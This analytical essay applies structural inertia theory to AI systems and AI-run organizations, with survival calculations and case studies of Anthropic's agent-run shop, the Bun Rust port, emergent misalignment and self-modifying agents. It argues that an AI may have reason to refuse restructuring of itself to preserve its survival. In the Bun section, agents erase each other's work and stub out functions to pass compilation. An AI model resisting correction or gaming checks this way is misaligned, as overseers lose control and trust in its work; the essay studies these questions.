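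Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, come closest to inertia theory. They argue that specialized agents are easier to monitor than general ones because they can do fewer things, but are harder to adapt to a new task. This resembles Hannan and Freeman's link between reliability and rigidity, though Xian and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than failure rates. They also say that how often an agent has to adapt depends on its environment. An agent that uses websites has to be changed more often than one that reads patient records, because websites change faster.

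Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, described almost the opposite situation in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He argues that if all the staff and managers are AIs, a firm can copy its best engineer, or a whole successful team, with all their unwritten knowledge. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who are not easy to copy. Patel says he is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how automated firms will work.

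No published work seems to apply structural inertia theory to an AI system's decision about its own design, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It combines Hannan and Freeman's claims about reorganization with Omohundro's picture of an agent that weighs changes to itself.

### The argument in five steps

1. The system works. It achieves its goals reliably, and its present risk of failure is low.
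2. Its reliability depends on many adjustments among its parts, which it cannot fully list.
3. A deep restructuring discards many of these adjustments, so the system is less reliable until it has replaced them.
4. If the system fails during the transition, it can no longer pursue its goals, however good the new design would have been.
5. A better design may therefore not be worth the transition, and the system may have good reason to keep the design it has.

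Suppose one AI agent in a hospital pharmacy forecasts how much of each drug the wards will use, and another places the orders. The forecasts are always about a tenth too low in winter, and the ordering agent has learned from past shortages to add a tenth. This correction is undocumented. If the hospital installs a perfect forecasting agent, the pharmacy will start to order too much in winter, even though the only part that changed has improved.

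The second premise is an empirical claim that will be truer of some systems than of others. Engineers could find the pharmacy's correction by comparing the forecasts with the orders. A similar correction inside a single trained network would be much harder to find, because it may be spread over very many weights.

The fourth premise depends on what the system's goals are. If an agent's goal is to keep a hospital supplied, its own failure does little harm to that goal when a successor takes over the work the next morning, but a great deal when nobody replaces it or the successor has different aims. A firm's managers usually care about the survival of their own firm, but an agent of the kind Omohundro describes values its survival mainly as a means to its goals.

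The conclusion is only that refusal may be reasonable, depending on how large the risk of the transition is, how long it lasts and how much better the new design would be.

### When is a better design worth the transition?

We can put numbers on the argument with the earlier formula for a clock reset. In this invented example, a system has a steady death rate of 0.02 a year, where death means permanently losing the ability to pursue its goals. A new design would lower the rate to 0.01, but restructuring would at first add 0.10, and this extra risk would fade at a rate of 0.3 per year. The table also shows a softer transition, in which the extra risk starts at 0.02.

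| Years after the decision | Alive out of 100, old design | Alive, hard transition | Alive, soft transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 91 | 97 |
| 5 | 90 | 73 | 90 |
| 10 | 82 | 66 | 85 |
| 20 | 67 | 59 | 77 |
| 33 | 52 | 52 | 67 |
| 50 | 37 | 43 | 57 |
| 100 | 14 | 26 | 34 |

The extra risk from the hard transition again adds up to one third, and the better design lowers the risk by only 0.01 a year, so for about 33 years the system is less likely to have survived than if it had not changed. Yet the change raises life expectancy from 50 years to about 72, because systems that survive the transition tend to last much longer.

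The right figure to use depends on what the system is for. The controller of a space probe that must work when it reaches a planet in ten years should keep its old design. A system that does equally valuable work every year should restructure if it has no end date. If it will be retired on a fixed date, restructuring gives more expected years of work only if that date is more than about 77 years away. The old design also does slightly better if each year's work is valued about 2 percent less than the previous year's.

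Reducing the extra risk at the start of the transition changes the answer much more than a modest change in the horizon does. If that extra risk is 0.02, the new design catches up after about five years, and life expectancy rises to about 94. An agent unsure whether to restructure may therefore do better to work on making the transition safer than on improving the new design.

The calculation treats the new design's death rate as certain. Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. With the hard transition, life expectancy is then about 49 years, slightly less than if the system had changed nothing. This uncertainty is close to what Hannan and Freeman assume about firms, that in an uncertain world luck mostly determines whether a new structure turns out better.

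### Which dangers would an AI system share with a firm?

The numbers would not be relevant to AI systems if those systems had no problems like the ones that make reorganizing dangerous for firms. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) argues that designers should borrow a feature of human organizations only if AI agents have the problem that the feature solves. According to Zhu, agents have limited attention and depend on one another's work, as people do, but status, morale and careers do not automatically carry over to them.

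The table applies the same test to the causes of harm in inertia theory.

| Cause of harm | In a firm | In an AI system or AI-run organization | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken routines | Habits that staff repeat without thinking | Workflows, instructions and learned behaviour | Partly |
| Staff learning | People need months to master new roles | Agents need new instructions or retraining | Weakly, if feedback is fast |
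| Internal politics | Departments defend budgets and jobs | Agents rewarded for different results work against one another | Weakly |
| Loss of outside trust | Clients and regulators knew the old firm | Users and regulators had tested the old version | Well |
| Cascades | One new rule forces changes in other units | One new component breaks others that use its output | Well, but each repair may be fast |
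| Opacity | Leaders can't see which units depend on which | Nobody can read most of what a network has learned | Well within a network, less between agents |

Routines are the most important case, because in the 1984 theory the same routines make an organization both reproducible and rigid. But an engineer can copy a program a thousand times and then edit it as easily as before. If an AI system can be reproducible without being rigid, Hannan and Freeman's explanation of why reliable organizations are inert does not apply to it.

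Rigidity may still arise when other programs depend on a component, because changing it forces changes in them, as in Hanson's account of architecture and in the cascade model. But if each repair took an hour instead of six months, the earlier 7.5-month cascade would take an hour and a quarter. Fast repairs help less if the first sign of a problem comes late. The pharmacy's agents could correct their orders in seconds, but they may not notice the surplus until the drugs start to expire.

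Patel thinks politics would largely disappear, since the staff of an automated firm could all be copies working from one plan. But he allows in a note to his essay that the conflict between managers and shareholders could get worse, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the firm while its owners would know almost nothing. Copies can also have conflicting incentives. If a hospital rewards one agent for short waiting lists and another for low overtime, they may resist each other's proposals even though they are copies.

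Trust takes time to build because people have to gather evidence. A hospital that approved a diagnostic system after a year's trial may want another year's trial after the system has been rebuilt, even if the rebuilding took a weekend, and the system's insurers might too. During that year the system does less work, and its owner may decide it isn't worth keeping.

### Backups, copies and fast retraining

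An AI system may be able to return to an earlier version of itself after a bad reorganization, which a firm cannot do, and this makes the fourth premise much weaker. Suppose backups save four out of five systems that would otherwise have failed because of the change, and that these systems can then repair the fault and continue with the new design. The hard transition in the table then becomes roughly the soft one, and the break-even point falls from 33 years to about five.

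Suber's essay lists three such safeguards: a machine could keep a backup, try the change on a copy, or set the change to undo itself after a time limit. He also saw that undoing the change does not undo what the machine did in the meantime. If the pharmacy's agents cancel a contract and the supplier sells the drugs elsewhere, restoring last week's version of the agents will not bring the drugs back.

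A backup also helps only if someone is willing to use it, and a machine whose goals have changed may prefer to stay as it is. Suber imagines an original, Hal 1.0, and a modified copy, Hal 1.1, each of which wants to erase the other. He suggests that the machine leave instructions beforehand, like a living will, on when others should restore it.

Zhu builds recovery into the design of an organization of agents. A permanent log records every accepted decision, so if the working memory is lost, the organization can rebuild its state by replaying the log, provided the files it refers to still exist. Teams restructure constantly, forming for a task and dissolving afterwards, and only the records and the rules for changing them stay rigid. Zhu has tried a prototype in small tests and makes no general claim about how well it performs.

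Testing a copy first is a stronger safeguard than anything a firm has, but it is best at catching common faults. Suppose a new design fails badly once in 10,000 tasks. A copy that attempts 1,000 test tasks has about a 90 percent chance of passing them all. If the system then handles 50,000 tasks a day, it will fail badly about five times on its first day. The testers would need about 30,000 tasks that resemble the real ones to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault.

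The live system also keeps changing while its owners test a copy. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* reports an interview in which Hanson gives this as a reason why complete rewrites of software often fail. If the hospital opens two new wards while engineers rebuild its pharmacy system, the new design will fit the hospital as it was before the wards opened. Hannan and Freeman made the same point about slow reorganizations. An AI system has the advantage if it can rebuild itself faster than its surroundings change.

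Using several agents to check a change helps less if they are all copies. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents that look separate may share an underlying model and its systematic errors. If three reviewers each miss a fault 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they are copies with the same blind spot.

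Exact copying of routines, which Patel emphasizes, has a different weakness. A routine is useful because it fits the routines around it. In the pharmacy, a perfect copy of the old ordering agent would keep adding a tenth to every winter order, which causes the surplus under the new forecasts. Copying works much better when an organization wants a second pharmacy like the first. This suggests avoiding the danger by leaving the working system alone and building a new one beside it, as Omohundro's system does when it builds a second agent instead of restructuring itself. The old system then can't fail halfway through a reorganization, though someone must eventually decide when to hand its work to the new one.

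Fast retraining shortens the dangerous period. If the extra risk in the hard transition faded ten times as fast, at a rate of 3 per year, the new design would catch up after just over three years. How fast a system can relearn depends partly on how soon it gets feedback. A coding agent can test a program immediately, but a system that advises farmers on what to plant gets feedback from only one harvest a year, however quickly its engineers can retrain it.

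Smaller steps also limit the damage from a failure. *Artificial Organisations* cites Herbert Simon's parable of a watchmaker who assembles a thousand parts in a single sequence and has to start again whenever someone interrupts him. His rival builds small units that hold together by themselves, so an interruption ruins only the unit he is working on. An AI system that can restructure in stages, each of which leaves it in working order, risks much less at any one stage. The argument for refusing to restructure is strongest when stages are impossible because the old and new parts cannot work together even briefly.

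### Selection without a choice

Even if every premise held for AI systems, the history of firms would not show that a system is right to refuse to restructure itself. The 1984 theory explains which organizations survive. Its claim that selection favours inertia does not assume that any organization compared the risks and decided against change. The later theorem by Hannan and colleagues, that median inertia rises in a closed population, does not assume this either.

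Comparing survival over a fixed period can even make the wrong choice look right. Suppose 200 systems have no end date and do equally valuable work every year. Half keep their old design, and half go through the hard transition in the table. After twenty years, 67 of the first group and 59 of the second are still running. Because most survivors never changed, an observer might conclude that keeping the old design was the better choice, although each of those unchanged systems would have had a longer life expectancy if it had restructured.

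AI systems also face a kind of selection that most firms do not, because their developers decide which ones to keep. A developer may retire a system that resists changes, which makes refusing to restructure more dangerous but leaves the risk of restructuring the same. If this adds 0.02 a year to the death rate of a system that keeps its old design, it takes about 11 years instead of 33 for the hard transition to improve a system's overall chance of survival.

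An AI-run firm might keep an inferior strategy for years, even if switching were perfectly safe, because it never tests the alternatives. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a formal model of an industry in which firms let AI agents choose their strategies and learn from the results. The market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agents' predictions are accurate for the strategies they use, but their experience gives them no reason to doubt their beliefs about strategies they never try.

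## 2025 and 2026: what happened when AI systems and AI-run organizations were restructured

Whether an AI system has good reason to refuse a restructuring depends partly on how much breaks and how long the repairs take. Since 2025, developers have reported on the restructuring of several working systems, including a shop run by AI agents and a large program that agents translated into another programming language. Most of these reports come from the companies that made the changes.

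### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first a single Claude agent called Claudius ran it. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling goods far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company changed almost everything about the shop.

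| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, in place of 3.7) | No separate figure |
| New tools, including customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost | Helpful, but no separate figure |
| Required checks before quoting a price or delivery date | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic promises |
| A second agent as chief executive | Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
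| A third agent to make custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |

The shop did better after the restructuring, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But the models, the tools and the division of labour all changed during the same months, and Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the shop had not changed.

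Anthropic would have needed to run each structure with each model to separate the effect of the structure from that of the models. The weekly results below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Old structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$100 | −$60 |
| New model | +$20 | +$80 |

The total improvement is $180 a week, but the new structure adds only $40 with the old model and $60 with the new one. A report that compares only the top left and bottom right cells can't show how much of the improvement came from the structure. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases, but the purpose was to test how well the setups resisted manipulation.

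The results for the two new agents are more informative about structure. The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, refused over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots, and the extra layer of management did little to catch mistakes. The merchandise agent was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles that let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

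Appointing a chief executive changes an organization's forms of authority, which Hannan and Freeman counted as core. They would expect such a change to cause confusion, and one incident seems to fit. While staff were voting on a name for the new executive, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to take back control. But staff had also fooled Claudius when no reorganization was under way, so the episode is weak evidence that the reorganization caused the confusion.

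The required checks fit the 1984 theory better. Anthropic considered them among the most effective changes and compared them to bureaucracy, because they give workers an institutional memory. In the theory, such routines make an organization reliable but also hard to change. The checks made the shop more reliable but not harder to change, since Anthropic added them by rewriting Claudius's instructions and could presumably remove them the same way. More forceful instructions also stopped most of the night-long conversations in which the two agents congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence".

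Anthropic was running the shop as an experiment and kept it open through its losses, so it could hardly have failed. The shop opened branches in New York and London before it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items. With Anthropic's support, it could survive a reorganization that might have closed an independent business.

### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to specify when the program should release each piece of memory. Mistakes in these instructions kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

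In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner had an interest in the result, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

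He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files, then ran up to 64 agents at once. For each file, one agent translated the code, two reviewed the translation for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it. When the agents had translated every file, none of the code worked yet, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

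The agents could find the remaining faults because Bun already had a large set of automatic tests. These were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 failed, and on May 14 the whole set passed on all six platforms.

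Bun's tests, built up over years, covered only some of the adjustments that made it reliable. The port also preserved many that the tests didn't cover, because Sumner asked for a close copy of the old Zig code in Rust, with the same architecture. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can quickly translate a program into another language, but weaker evidence about a redesign that changes how the parts work together.

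### What broke?

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves it out of the finished program. One such instruction kept web pages up to date while a developer edited them, and in some projects it silently stopped running.

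Another fault resembles a short cascade. An agent filled in a temporary number for the size of a storage block, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Like the forgotten rules in the 2003 theory, the error predated the change.

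In one case an improvement made a test fail. The test fed Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message, because the old version ran out of working memory. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file. The pharmacy's ordering agent had the same problem when it received better forecasts.

Cases like this make it hard to judge a complaint about the tests. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May 2026, critics said the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says they skipped or deleted none, but they may still have changed some. Changing a test that requires an unnecessary error would be legitimate, but every change weakens the claim that both versions passed the same tests.

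### How long did the recovery take?

The translation took 11 days, but it was another 14 weeks before the Rust version became the stable release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 14 | Sumner adopts the Rust code for future versions |
| June 17 | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts to use the Rust version |
| July 7 | An announced release date passes |
| August 20 | Version 1.4.0, the first stable release in Rust |
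| October 10 | Version 1.4.3 fixes 166 more issues |

Shortly before the release, Tero Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his own work to Bun, complained about a series of broken promises. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, he counted more than 5,000 proposed code changes waiting for a decision, called the gap between stable versions the longest in Bun's history since 2022, and blamed the delays on problems caused by the rewrite. But the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026), list more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features, which would have taken time in any language.

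Users found more faults after the release. In the notes for Bun 1.4.1, the developers labelled at least 15 of the faults they fixed as regressions, meaning things that had worked before 1.4.0. One caused web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less to time out too early. Bun 1.4.2 then fixed a fault that 1.4.1 had introduced. The notes do not link these faults to the translation, and the developers had also rewritten other components for the same release, including the one that handles web traffic. It is therefore unclear how many regressions the translation caused beyond the 19 known ones.

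The new version also seems better for users. Sumner reports that it fixed 128 faults still present in the last Zig version and ran 2 to 5 percent faster. Prisma, a company that runs other people's applications, tested one known memory leak on both versions. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, and the system eventually shut it down for using too much memory. The Rust version stayed at or below about 118 megabytes for 4,096 repetitions. Prisma also found that database connections that used to freeze after a pause now recovered.

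Piirainen argued that the same effort might have repaired the Zig code. He also pointed to the sections of the new code that switch off some of Rust's safety checks, which make up about 4 percent of the code by Sumner's count. Sumner partly answered the first point when he described an earlier attempt to fix a memory leak in Zig. The team did not adopt that fix because, without automatic release of memory, they could not be confident it was correct. Neither man can say how a year of careful work in Zig would have turned out.

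The old version stayed available throughout, so nobody depended on Bun while it was half translated. But Anthropic took a risk by moving Claude Code to the new version two months before the stable release. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and found that it contained the unreleased version. Sumner says hardly anyone had noticed.

Bun's developers have since combined agents' speed with a stricter check. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes a translation of another program, which looks for errors in TypeScript code. The translation passes all 51,210 of the original's official tests, but the developers did not consider that enough, so they deliberately misconfigured 72 public projects and compared the two programs' error messages line by line. This kind of comparison can reveal differences that no test writer thought of, but it works only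 if the new system is meant to do exactly what the old one did. An AI system that restructures itself to make better decisions should sometimes disagree with its earlier version, and someone then has to judge which is right.

### Reorganizing 64 agents

Sumner also had to reorganize the agents while they were translating Bun. About two minutes after he set them to work on all the files, some of them began running commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work. He had Claude forbid these commands in the agents' instructions, and later divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, with 16 in each.

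Later, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify it. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that the problem stopped a few hours after this one change.

These repairs are the closest the reports come to measuring viscosity, the time a unit takes to adjust after a change elsewhere. An office of 64 people would probably need days or weeks to adjust to a new division of labour. But both problems were easy to see, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for them. He also changed rules that the agents had followed only for minutes or days, so they had few settled habits. An organization of agents that had worked for years might have made many more undocumented adjustments, like the pharmacy's extra tenth in winter.

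### Narrow training with broad effects

An engineer who edits a program can usually see which lines changed, but further training changes very many of a network's weights at once, and its effects can spread widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone does not explain it.

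This shows how a small change can do widespread damage, as the second premise of the inertia argument suggests. Many of the trained model's behaviours change together because they depend on the same weights, whereas in a cascade in the 2003 sense, units adjust one after another. No further adjustment follows in the model, and the harmful answers continue until someone notices them and retrains it.

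Faster repairs and looser connections shorten a cascade, but neither helps when all the behaviours share one set of weights. Testers instead have to check behaviour far from the subject of the training. They also have to check old skills, because a network that learns a new task can get worse at earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-modifying AI that would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. The proof would have to account for the risks of making the change as well as the benefits of the new code. Nobody found a practical way to build a Gödel machine.

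*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with trial and error. The system starts with a coding agent that modifies its own program. It archives the new agents that still work, discards the rest, and picks some from the archive as parents for new versions. It never has to give up a working agent to try a new one, much as Omohundro's system could build a second agent rather than alter itself.

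The archive greatly reduces the risk of being left without a working agent. If, to take an invented figure, one in five changes left an agent unable to work, an agent that edited its only copy ten times would have about an 11 percent chance of still working. A search that keeps the parent agents would waste a fifth of its attempts but always have a working agent to return to. A high rate of breakage would therefore be a good reason for a single agent without backups not to modify itself, but it would only moderately slow the search.

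In the 2025 version, agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. But according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other designs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and perform better in several domains. A mistake in that procedure could affect every later change, so the procedure is central in the cascade model's sense.

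The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two further approaches. Live-SWE-Agent changes itself while working on a task, mainly by making new tools. If a new tool fails, the agent can probably do without it, so this is a fairly peripheral kind of change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. This could favour a change that makes an agent worse at first but gives later versions more room to improve. A system that judged changes only by their immediate results would reject such a change, just as a manager who looks only at the first year after a reorganization may miss its benefits.

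### Why these cases do not give a death rate

Searches such as the Darwin Gödel Machine produce many agents and record when each was changed, so their data come closest to what organizational ecologists use. Researchers could use these records to calculate what share of changes break an agent. But the unchanged agents are stored in an archive and do no work, so they have no failure rate to compare with that of the changed agents. To tell whether restructuring raises the risk of failure, researchers would need to track both changed and unchanged systems in daily use.

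The other reports describe one shop and one program, and both changes went well enough for their developers to publish an account. On May 5, while the agents were still translating Bun, Sumner suggested in an online discussion that the new code might never be used. If the translation had gone badly, he could have deleted the new code and continued with Zig, and few people outside the company would have known much about the attempt. Published cases will leave out many abandoned attempts like this, just as a register of completed reorganizations leaves out those that firms abandoned.

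A few successes are also weak evidence about small risks. If ten systems were restructured and none failed, the risk of failure could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Researchers would have to follow about 1,100 restructured systems and 1,100 unchanged ones for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the yearly failure rate from 2 to 4 percent.

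Companies that run thousands of agents may already have much of the necessary information in their logs. They would need to record when each restructuring began, whether they completed or reversed it, and when and why they retired each system. They would also have to define failure in advance. A company may shut down an agent because it no longer works or because a better model has come out, and counting both as failures would cause the same confusion as counting every merger as a firm's death.
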